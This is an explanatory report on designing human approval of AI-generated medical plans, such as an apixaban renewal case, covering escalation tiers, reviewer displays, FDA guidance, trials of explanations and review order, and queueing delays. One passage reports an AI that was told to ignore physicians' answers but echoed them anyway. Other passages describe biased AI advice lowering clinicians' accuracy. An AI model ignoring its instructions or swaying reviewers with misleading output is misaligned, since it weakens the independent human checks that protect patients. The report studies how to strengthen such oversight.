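Sorting alerts by severity may help. *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* describes a comparison of two hospitals by Paterno and colleagues (2009). Clinicians accepted all of the most severe warnings at the hospital that sorted its alerts into levels, but only 34% at the one that did not. The hospitals may have differed in other ways too. The software may also not have let clinicians refuse the most severe warnings, which would explain a rate of exactly 100%. If so, the result shows that a hard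 stop works, but is little evidence of whether sorting made clinicians more attentive.

Choosing the levels is difficult. *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* found no clear consensus on how many there should be. One of its experts argued that an interaction should count as more severe when an easy alternative exists, since the patient then has less reason to accept the risk. For drugs such as apixaban, whose dose depends on the patient's age and kidney function, *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy* recommends including both in the alert.

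Repairing a bad rule may take less work than adding levels. In the teaching hospital, a single pairing of two kinds of blood thinner produced almost half of the very severe alerts. The software also caused false alarms because it searched too wide a period for overlapping drugs and did not account for details such as the patient's heart tracing. An AI service could look for the same problem by listing its most frequent triggers and checking how often each leads to a changed plan.

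People can also fail to escalate their own doubts. A junior who calls a senior at night risks looking incompetent or wasting the senior's time, while the benefit goes to a patient who may never know about the call. The junior doctors in the sepsis simulation often asked for a second opinion, but they did not have to wake anyone to get it. Their requests may therefore be a better measure of how often juniors feel unsure than of how often they would call.

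A compulsory trigger makes calling a senior easier, because the junior clinician does not have to justify the interruption. Residents in the trial of night-time specialists had such a rule for new admissions and critical events. A service could require its nurse practitioners to escalate any apixaban renewal where the creatinine is 1.5 or more. They would still need to be free to escalate for other reasons, since no list of thresholds covers a patient who sounds unwell.

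A nurse practitioner may also stop escalating cases if the physician sends back three in ten, as the top tier of AI agents did with the cases escalated to it. The service might then take the drop in escalations as progress. Comparing escalation rates between reviewers, and between day and night, could reveal this reluctance, provided that someone also audits a random sample of the plans each reviewer did not escalate.

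## What a reviewer needs to see

No reviewer can tell that the 82-year-old's apixaban dose is wrong without seeing the latest creatinine result, however many tiers the plan passes through.

Suppose a share *u* of an AI's wrong plans look wrong only in the light of information that the reviewers don't have. If each reviewer misses a share *m* of the other wrong plans, and those misses are unrelated, *k* reviewers together miss

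*u* + (1 − *u*)*m*ᵏ

If 30% of wrong plans have errors that reviewers can't detect from what they are shown (*u*), and each reviewer independently misses 40% of the other wrong plans (*m*), then one reviewer misses 58% of all wrong plans, two miss 41% and three miss 34%. Both starting figures are invented. Adding more reviewers can't bring the share missed below 30%. A single reviewer who can also see the missing information in the record, and checks it just as carefully, misses 40%, slightly fewer than two reviewers without it.

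Besides facts about the patient, a reviewer might also need the AI's reasons and sources, its limits and uncertainty, and the actions taken at earlier tiers. In the apixaban case, the AI's reasons are true and its confidence could well be high, so neither would expose the mistake. A warning that the AI had no kidney results would be more useful, because the reviewer would know what to look for. If the nurse practitioner has already found the creatinine result, a note about it saves the physician from having to find it again.

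### Utah's argument about health records

In its May 2026 memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether Doctronic should need a patient's full health record before renewing a prescription. A full record can show a trend, such as a heart rate that has become too slow on the current dose. It may list something the patient doesn't mention, such as a recent pregnancy, or bipolar disorder in someone who takes an antidepressant. It may also show that a hospital stopped a drug that still looks active in the pharmacy data, which is a record of fills.

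The memorandum sets out three options. Under Option A, Doctronic could renew a prescription only if it could retrieve the patient's record from another provider or the patient agreed to a free telehealth appointment with a Doctronic clinician, who would start a new record. Under Option B, Doctronic would recommend the same steps, but patients could decline both, give a reason and still use the service. Option C would leave the pilot unchanged.

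The office chose Option B mainly because it expected a strict requirement to add little safety. It argued that the drug list already excluded the treatments that depend most on recent results, and that physicians were still reviewing every renewal. It also pointed out that pharmacists, telehealth companies and busy clinics often renew prescriptions with no better information. A strict requirement could exclude people without a regular doctor, who make up 22.1% of Utah adults by one estimate. The office also wanted to learn why patients decline to share their records, which could help it improve access to records elsewhere.

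The memorandum contains a strong argument against this choice. An emergency doctor without the patient's record can still examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may remember them, but a text conversation with an AI offers neither safeguard. Doctronic's pilot covers long-term illness, where the office concedes that missing information matters most, because the right dose depends on how the patient's kidneys, blood pressure or mood have changed.

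According to the office, Option A comes closest to what the pilot's critics want. The critics' position is stronger than it looks from the figures on access, because a patient with no regular doctor could still use the service by accepting the free appointment. Physician review is also a poor substitute for the record when the physician is missing the same information as the AI, and physicians will no longer review every renewal in the pilot's last phase.

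For apixaban, the critics are right that encouragement is not enough. The office in effect agrees, since it separately proposes to require current laboratory values. But Option A would not guarantee a creatinine result either. The memorandum reports that 96% of general hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians used certified electronic records in 2021, but many of these systems still exchange information poorly. A telehealth clinician would also have to order a blood test. Requiring the result that determines the dose protects the patient better than requiring a record that may not contain it, and it spares people who take hay fever tablets an unnecessary records search.

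### The screen that physicians helped design

Before testing g-AMIE, Google's researchers asked 10 outpatient physicians what they would want to see when approving an AI's plan. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* describes the hour-long video interviews. The physicians, who had between six and more than 30 years of experience, first explained how they use patient charts to make decisions, then spent 20 minutes sketching their ideal screen. The researchers suggested imagining the AI as a resident who checks in by text before finishing a visit.

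All 10 wanted a SOAP note, a standard format that separates what the patient reports (subjective), examination and test results (objective), the likely diagnoses (assessment) and the next steps (plan). They also wanted the full conversation, to see how the AI had reached its conclusions and to think of further questions. They wanted to be able to edit any section of the note before the patient saw the result.

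The finished screen shows the patient's main complaint at the top, the transcript on the left, the SOAP note in the middle and a draft message to the patient on the right. The physician can edit everything except the transcript and a standard message offering a follow-up. The physician then either sends the drafted message or requests a follow-up consultation.

The transcript lets a physician check the note against what the patient said. In one simulated case, g-AMIE's note left out the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and then gave reasons why an inflamed gallbladder was less likely. The reasoning would look sound to a physician who read only the note, but the transcript includes the pain, which undermines that reasoning.

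A transcript won't include a blood result that the patient never mentioned, though. The interviewed physicians expected to read the note alongside data from the health record, but the trial used actors in text chats. The objective section therefore contained only what the actors reported and was often empty. Where the conversation contained no information, the software wrote "N/A". An "N/A" beside laboratory tests might prompt a careful reviewer to look for the 82-year-old's creatinine, but reviewers will learn to ignore it if nearly every note has one. A specific warning, such as "No creatinine result: cannot check apixaban dose", would be harder to overlook.

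After the trial, the researchers interviewed seven of the physicians who had used the screen. They liked the SOAP format but found g-AMIE's account of the patient's history too dense and wanted it in bullet points. They also wanted the screen to state whether the patient was in an emergency department or an ordinary clinic, and to let them order tests or arrange emergency care. The researchers did not compare the screen with another one, and the physicians' edits did not reliably improve g-AMIE's drafts, so the screen's popularity with them is weak evidence that it helps reviewers catch errors.

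### The FDA's test for independent review

US law also has a test for what a clinician must be able to see, but uses it to decide which software counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software that meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with medical information such as test results or guidelines, and must support a health professional's decisions. It must also let that professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

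The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued in January, explains how the agency interprets the condition about independent review. It recommends telling clinicians which patients the software is for, what data it uses, and how its developers built and tested it. The software should show the relevant facts about the patient and flag missing or corrupted data. It should put the most important information first, since a reviewer can miss a crucial fact in a long report.

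In one of the guidance's examples, a program that lists treatments for kidney failure can pass if it shows how the patient matches each criterion in the guidelines and whether any expected data were missing. In another, a program that ranks depression treatments fails because clinicians cannot read the full studies behind the ranking or see which studies best match the patient, even though the program identifies the patient data it used.

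Software for urgent decisions also fails the test, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to check the basis for its advice. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA still hasn't explained which decisions count as time-critical. A physician with 40 renewals to approve before lunch may have no more time than one treating an emergency, but in its examples of software that passes, the FDA assumes that clinicians have "sufficient time and training". The test is about what the software is meant to let clinicians do, so a product can pass even if its users approve every plan without reading the reasons.

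In the apixaban renewal, an AI that uses only pharmacy data could report that no expected information was missing, because its designers never listed a creatinine result as expected. The guidance partly closes this loophole. Under it, a recommendation's inputs should not "omit material information", and creatinine is clearly material to the dose. But the guidance is not binding, and developers may meet the legal test in other ways. The exemption also covers only software that advises health professionals, so it fits a service with approval before release much better than one whose AI sends renewals straight to the pharmacy.

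### Do explanations expose errors?

The FDA's approach is based on the assumption that clinicians will judge a recommendation better if they can see the reasons for it. Experiments only partly support this assumption.

The older imaging experiment in which biased AI lowered accuracy by about 11 percentage points also tested explanations. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, randomised 457 clinicians to see AI predictions with or without image-based explanations. The clinicians judged written cases with chest X-rays of patients with sudden breathing failure.

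| AI predictions | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Systematically biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Clinicians diagnosed 73.0% of conditions correctly without AI. Their accuracy fell when they used the biased model, and explanations recovered about two percentage points of that loss, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Even if the true effect were about seven points, the top of the plausible range, explanations would have recovered less than two-thirds of the lost accuracy.

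Language models can give their reasons in words, which ought to be easier to check. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. In their study, 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and scans. Some had no AI help. The others saw GPT-4 output in the form of a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

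Radiologists who saw the AI's reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI and 7.2 points higher than those who saw only the diagnosis. Some of this gain may have come from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. Seeing the reasoning made no significant difference in cases where the AI was right in every format or wrong in every format. But that comparison leaves out many of the cases in which AI help could matter most, so it doesn't rule out a benefit from the reasoning.

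The most important result for approval is how often radiologists accepted a wrong diagnosis. They accepted 30.4% of wrong diagnoses that came with step-by-step reasoning, about the same as the 25% to 31% they accepted with little or no explanation. With the ranked list, they accepted a wrong first choice 63% to 80% of the time. These rates do not support Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that explaining the reasoning helps physicians identify errors. The rates are also imprecise, since GPT-4 gave a wrong diagnosis in only four of the 20 cases when it showed its reasoning.

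The poor result for the ranked list is surprising, because doctors consider several diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early. A list with a reason for each entry may look more thorough than it is. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that explanations can increase trust in wrong advice.

An explanation of the apixaban renewal could have the same effect, because every reason the AI gives for it is true. A more useful display would show the label's three dosing criteria next to the patient's age, weight and creatinine, with an obvious blank for any missing value. The reviewer could then check the dose instead of judging how convincing the explanation sounds. Neither experiment tested such a display.

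### Should the clinician answer first?

A service could also ask reviewers for their own answer before showing them the AI's. In the simulated intensive-care ward, physicians chose their own dose first and then stopped most of the dangerous doses the AI recommended, but the study had no comparison group that saw the AI's recommendation first.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) made that comparison for diagnosis in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. They randomly assigned 70 physicians either to see an AI's analysis of written cases before answering, or to record their own answers first, then see the AI's analysis and revise. In both groups, the AI could also summarize where it and the physician agreed and disagreed.

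Physicians who saw the AI first scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% before seeing the AI and 82% afterwards. The 3-point gap between the two final scores could be due to chance. But the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, with a plausible range from 1.1 to 16.

This doesn't settle which order is safer for approving treatment plans. The AI averaged 87% on its own, so a physician who leaned towards its answer would usually have done better. The trial included no planted errors in the AI's analysis, though a reviewer's independent judgement matters most when the AI is wrong. Among physicians who answered first, seeing the AI's analysis improved the score for the diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered it in 12.

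The AI was also influenced by the physicians. When physicians answered first, they pasted their answers into the system along with the case. The AI had instructions to ignore those answers, but its list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of the sampled cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A service that wants two independent opinions should therefore hide the physician's and the AI's answers from each other until it has recorded both.

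A reviewer also needs the original facts, whichever answer comes first. In one trial case, the AI said a patient had a fever, and a physician objected that the case description did not say so. The AI then agreed that the recorded temperature, 99.6°F, was not technically a fever. The physician could challenge the AI because the case description was available.

Answering first would also help with the apixaban renewal. A physician who has to enter a dose for an 82-year-old needs the creatinine result to apply the label, so they would notice if it were missing. The extra step seems worthwhile for a blood thinner, but probably not for every hay fever prescription.

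### A one-page handover for the apixaban case

Clinicians already use structured formats to hand patients over to one another, such as SBAR (situation, background, assessment and recommendation). *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* cites a systematic review as evidence that routine use of SBAR improves patient safety. But that evidence comes from handovers between people, and an AI may need a different format. Goodman and Morgan (2026), in *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research more than ever*, call for studies of how much information an AI should hand over, when, and in what form. They warn that a doctor given too little information may miss something, while too much could bury the important details or lead to unnecessary tests.

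If the nurse practitioner finds the 82-year-old's creatinine result and escalates the plan to the family physician at tier 2, the physician could receive a single page like this one. Some details about timing and earlier results are invented for the example.

| On the page | What it says | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision needed | Which apixaban dose should this patient take? Now on 5 mg twice daily for atrial fibrillation, with two days of tablets left. | Judgement |
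| Dosing criteria | Reduce to 2.5 mg twice daily if at least two apply. Age 80 or more: patient is 82. Weight 60 kg or less: patient weighs 70 kg. Creatinine 1.5 mg/dL or more: patient's was 1.6 last week. | The drug label |
| Recent change | Creatinine was 1.2 six months ago. Link to both results. | Judgement |
| Not yet known | Whether the rise will last, whether the patient is dehydrated, and whether there has been any bleeding. | FDA guidance recommends flagging unknowns |
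| Earlier review | The nurse practitioner opened the clinic record, found the new result and escalated because tier 1 cannot edit a dose. Direct phone number. | Judgement |
| AI's plan, hidden until the physician enters a dose | Renew 5 mg twice daily for 90 days. Regular fills, no newer prescription, no interacting drug. The AI had no laboratory results. | Mixed evidence on explanations; no trial of this order with planted errors |
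| Available actions | Change the dose, authorise a short supply, repeat the blood test, phone the patient or ask a cardiologist. | Similar requests from g-AMIE's reviewers |

The dosing criteria have the strongest support, because nobody can apply the label without those three values. Keeping the handover to one page is a matter of judgement, but some treating doctors in Boston had no chance to read AMIE's summary, which is a reason to keep it short. Hiding the AI's plan is more debatable. The physician already knows the current dose and can guess that the nurse practitioner doubts it, so hiding the plan may do little to keep the physician's judgement independent.

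A service could test the page by giving it to half its physicians and the AI's usual summary to the other half, with the same planted dosing errors in both. Some test cases should leave the creatinine result blank, to see whether physicians ask for it or approve the dose without it.

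## What does waiting for approval cost?

The 82-year-old in the handover has two days of apixaban left, so the physician needs to give the right answer before it runs out. Even a service that appears to have enough reviewers can be too slow.

Suppose plans reach one reviewer at random, at an average of *λ* an hour, and the reviewer can handle an average of 12 an hour, or one every five minutes. In the simplest queueing model, the average time from a plan's arrival to a decision is

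1/(12 − *λ*) hours

When 9 plans arrive an hour, each takes an average of 20 minutes to get through review, including the wait. At 11 an hour the average is 60 minutes, even though the reviewer is still idle for about five minutes an hour. This is because plans tend to arrive in clusters, and a reviewer with so little slack takes a long time to clear each cluster. At 11.5 plans an hour the average is two hours, and at 12 or more the backlog keeps growing.

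Now suppose the reviewer escalates a fifth of the plans to a physician, who needs an average of 20 minutes for each.

| Plans arriving per hour | Average time at tier 1 | Average time at tier 2 | Total for an escalated plan | Average over all plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 20 minutes | 50 minutes | 70 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 11 | 60 minutes | 75 minutes | 135 minutes | 75 minutes |

A small rise in escalations can cause long delays at tier 2. At 11 plans an hour, the physician receives a fifth of them, or 2.2 an hour, and can handle 3. If a more sensitive trigger escalated a quarter of plans instead, the physician would receive 2.75 an hour, and the average time at tier 2 would rise from 75 minutes to four hours.

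The model assumes that plans arrive independently at a steady average rate, that review times vary widely, and that no patient gives up. It also assumes that each tier has one reviewer, who is always on duty and takes plans in order. Real services break most of these assumptions. Requests may surge on a Monday morning, and if nobody works overnight, a plan that arrives at 6 p.m. waits until the next day. The queue is shorter when review times vary less. If every review took exactly five minutes, the average time at 11 plans an hour would be about 33 minutes instead of 60. Sharing work also reduces the average, to about 31 minutes for two reviewers with a joint queue of 22 plans an hour.

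The easiest way to shorten the queue is to read less carefully. A reviewer who spends four minutes on each plan instead of five can handle 15 plans an hour instead of 12. If 11 plans arrive each hour, the average time to a decision falls from 60 minutes to 15. A manager who looks only at waiting times would see an improvement, even if the reviewer saved that minute by no longer opening the laboratory results.

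### What delay does to the patient

A patient with sepsis can deteriorate within hours, so even an hour in a queue could be dangerous, and a clinician already at the bedside needs to approve the AI's plan. For cancer surgery and chemotherapy, the relevant delays are usually measured in weeks. A weekly tumour board adds an average wait of three and a half days if cases arrive evenly through the week, and a case that misses the agenda waits another seven days.

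Most of the evidence linking delay to deaths in sepsis and cancer is observational, because researchers can't ethically randomly assign patients to wait. Doctors often treat the sickest patients first, which can make delay look safer than it is. Hospitals that are slow to treat may also give worse care in other ways, which can make delay look more dangerous than it is.

Statins lower cholesterol to prevent heart attacks and strokes over many years, so we can infer that waiting a day for a renewal should rarely matter, especially if the patient still has tablets. With apixaban, the number of tablets left matters more than the length of the queue. A two-day wait is harmless to someone with three weeks' supply, but the 82-year-old would run out. A service could therefore sort its queue by how soon each patient's supply ends, and ask patients to request renewals two weeks early. In the earlier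 escalation rule, the harm from delay would then be close to zero for most renewals.

### How much work approval takes

The French health insurer Alan lets its AI answer patients before a doctor has checked the reply, so they don't wait for approval. Its members can message a doctor through an app, and in summer 2024 the company added Mo, an AI system that answers their medical questions if they agree. *Conversational Medical AI* (Lizée, Beaucoté and colleagues, 2024) describes a three-week randomised trial of Mo that autumn. Mo replied at once, and a general practitioner (GP) had to rate each message within 15 minutes. The GP could stop Mo at any point or hide a message, which meant taking over the conversation. When the exchange ended, the GP had to review all of it and write to the patient.

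Patients offered Mo waited a median of 0.2 minutes for each reply, versus 4.8 minutes in the comparison group. These times do not measure the doctors' workload. Mo sent 1,265 messages and completed 298 conversations, so a GP typically rated about four messages per conversation, then assessed the whole conversation and contacted the patient. Answering a simple question directly might have taken the GP less time.

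The GPs rated 45 messages as poor and hid three. Lizée and colleagues report that the hidden messages caused no harm. But patients talking with Mo replied after a median of about one minute, so many of them would have read and acted on a bad message well before the 15 minutes were up. Alan limited this risk by keeping Mo out of some conversations, including those with signs of mental distress, and the chat service did not issue prescriptions. The GPs judged none of the 298 conversations dangerous overall, though one contained potentially dangerous inaccuracies. By the rule of three, the true rate of dangerous conversations could still be as high as 1%. Alan's own doctors made these judgements, and most of the researchers worked for the company.

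Mo used models from 2024. The live supervision in Brodeur and colleagues' 2025 Boston trial of AMIE was much more labour-intensive, and the physician also talked to each patient afterwards to clear up concerns and correct any errors. Nobody had to wait for a review, but the physician could not do anything else while supervising. A clinic could justify that for 100 research patients, but doing it routinely would save no physician time.

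Approving a finished draft is less work than writing one, but it does not always save much time. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* reports a 40% saving in physician time, which would let each physician handle roughly two-thirds more patients. But according to Scientific American's *The AI scribe that lets doctors stop typing and start listening*, clinicians at Stanford found using AI-written visit notes less tiring than writing their own, but spent so long reviewing, editing and approving them that they saved little time.

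For prescription renewals, the expense of approval may be a bigger burden than the wait. At the $15 assumed earlier for a short review, a physician's check would cost almost four times the $4 that Doctronic charged for a renewal. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says the pilot is tracking how promptly patients get refills, along with workflow efficiency and cost, and that the findings will be public. Readers could use those figures to tell whether Doctronic's physicians are so close to capacity that a few more requests an hour would cause long delays.

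### Would faster renewals save lives?

In its May 2026 memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy argues that slow prescription renewals are dangerous. New patients in Utah may wait weeks or months for an appointment, while an AI could renew an eligible prescription in minutes. The office says that failure to take medicines as prescribed (non-adherence) is associated with about 125,000 US deaths a year and $100–300 billion in avoidable spending.

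The office cites Iuga and McGuire (2014), *Adherence and health care costs*, for both figures, but that review contains only the spending estimate, not the 125,000 deaths. An older review by Viswanathan, Golin and colleagues, *Interventions to Improve Adherence to Self-administered Medications for Chronic Diseases*, gives the number of deaths. It cites a 2003 meta-analysis of trials of ways to improve adherence, which is an unlikely source for a national death count.

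Katrina Firlik, a neurosurgeon who co-founded a company that sells adherence programmes, tried to find the number's original source. In KevinMD's *The unstoppable momentum of a medical fact with no source* (2022), she describes following the citations back to a US government report on deaths, which did not mention non-adherence. The report drew on death certificates, and doctors can't enter non-adherence as a cause of death. Firlik used the number in her company's pitch to investors anyway, partly because competitors did, and later dropped it. She suspects the true figure is higher.

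The number has also changed meaning as people have repeated it. HCPLive's *Why getting patients to take cardiac medications is a challenge* quotes heart specialists who apparently apply it to cardiovascular disease alone, while *The silent epidemic of non-adherence*, a summary of a 2024 congress, applies it to all disease.

In *Health and Economic Burden of Poor Medication Adherence in the United States*, Thompson, Wang and colleagues (2005) modelled deaths from coronary heart disease and attributed 37,000 a year, about 8% of the total, to poor adherence to drugs for blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. They assumed that half of patients take their medicines poorly and warn that the results depend on that assumption. One of them worked for the drug company Sanofi-Aventis.

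Any such estimate has to separate the drug's effect from other differences between patients who take it reliably and those who don't. *The Benefits and Risks of Adherence to Medical Therapy* (Scialli, Saavedra and Fugh-Berman) cites a meta-analysis in which patients who reliably took a placebo had 44% lower mortality than those who did not. The placebo can't explain a difference that large. People who take their tablets reliably probably also look after themselves in other ways, so comparing them with people who don't will exaggerate how many lives the tablets save.

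Trials avoid much of this problem, and their results are mixed. Viswanathan and colleagues reviewed 62 trials of ways to help patients take their medicines. Adherence improved in 33, and in 18 of those at least one health outcome improved too. Faster renewal doesn't help a patient who is on the wrong drug, and taking a harmful drug reliably can make things worse. Scialli and colleagues report that in trials of drugs to suppress abnormal heart rhythms, the odds of death were almost three times as high among patients who took them reliably, though the estimate was very imprecise.

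Even if the figure of 125,000 deaths were right, faster renewals could prevent only those that happen because a prescription runs out and the patient can't easily get another. Many patients stop well before that. Neiman, Ruppar and colleagues (2017) report in *CDC Grand Rounds* that Americans never fill about one in five new prescriptions and take about half of the rest incorrectly. In a survey of 10,000 patients cited by Iuga and McGuire, the most common reasons for missing medicines were forgetting (24%), side effects (20%), cost (17%) and doubt that the drug would do much (14%). If each patient gave one reason, at most a quarter missed medicines for any other reason, including trouble getting a renewal.

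Suppose 5% of deaths from non-adherence follow a lapsed prescription, and a fast renewal service reaches a fifth of those patients in time. It would prevent 1% of deaths from non-adherence, or 1,250 a year if the national total is 125,000. With Thompson's figure of 37,000 heart deaths, 1% would be 370. Both of the starting percentages are invented, but they show how much smaller the benefit Utah can expect is than the headline number. Preventing hundreds of deaths would still be well worthwhile, provided wrong renewals did not cause as many.

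Utah's argument also supports AI renewals better than it supports dropping physician approval. If the alternative is a three-week wait for an appointment, an AI renewal that waits an hour for a physician's approval still saves more than 99% of that time. Approval threatens that benefit only if the queue grows to days or if paying physicians makes the service too expensive to run.

### When nobody answers in time

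A service can set a time limit for each review, but it must also decide what happens when the limit passes. It can hold the plan, release it or give the patient a short bridging supply. It can also try to avoid the delay by having two reviewers work at once or by checking plans after release.

| Design | Risk it accepts |
|---|---|
| Hold the plan until someone reviews it | The patient goes without treatment |
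| Give a bridging supply | The patient stays on a wrong drug or dose for longer |
| Release the plan when time runs out | Errors reach patients unchecked when reviewers are busiest |
| Have two reviewers work in parallel | Reviewers spend time on plans that needed only one of them |
| Release first and review later | Harm happens before the check |

Holding a prescription until a clinician approves it is reasonable for a new acne cream, or for a statin when the patient has plenty of tablets, but it is a poor default for apixaban. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, an emergency refill from a Utah pharmacist can cover 30 days or the quantity last dispensed. A 30-day refill would give the 82-year-old 60 tablets at twice the recommended strength, whereas a three-day refill would give them six and still protect them against clots while the physician checked the creatinine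 result. The supply should therefore last only as long as the review needs, and someone has to make sure the review happens before it runs out.

Automatic release after a time limit can weaken a rule that plans must be approved before release. In the queue model, a single reviewer would miss a two-hour limit for about 2% of plans when 10 arrive an hour and about 14% when 11 arrive. With automatic release, those plans would go to patients unapproved and be checked later. Which patients were affected would depend on chance rather than on how safe their plans were. Reviewers might also leave difficult cases until the limit passed to avoid deciding them. Automatic release may be tolerable for hay fever tablets, but the service should count every plan it releases this way.

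Parallel review cuts the time by less than half, because each plan has to wait for the slower reviewer. With 9 plans an hour and two reviewers who can each handle 12, review takes an average of 40 minutes in sequence and about 28 in parallel. Parallel review also makes it easier to keep the two judgements separate. But in the earlier two-tier example, the physician would receive all 9 plans an hour and can handle only 3. Parallel review makes sense for plans that clearly need two opinions from the start, such as a cancer operation.

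Review after release suits treatments that a patient can stop without lasting harm, as long as the check comes before much harm is likely. The reviewer must also be able to reach the patient. Alan's GPs had patients' contact details for emergencies, but a physician who finds a dangerous prescription renewal on Friday evening may have only the number of a pharmacy that has closed for the night.
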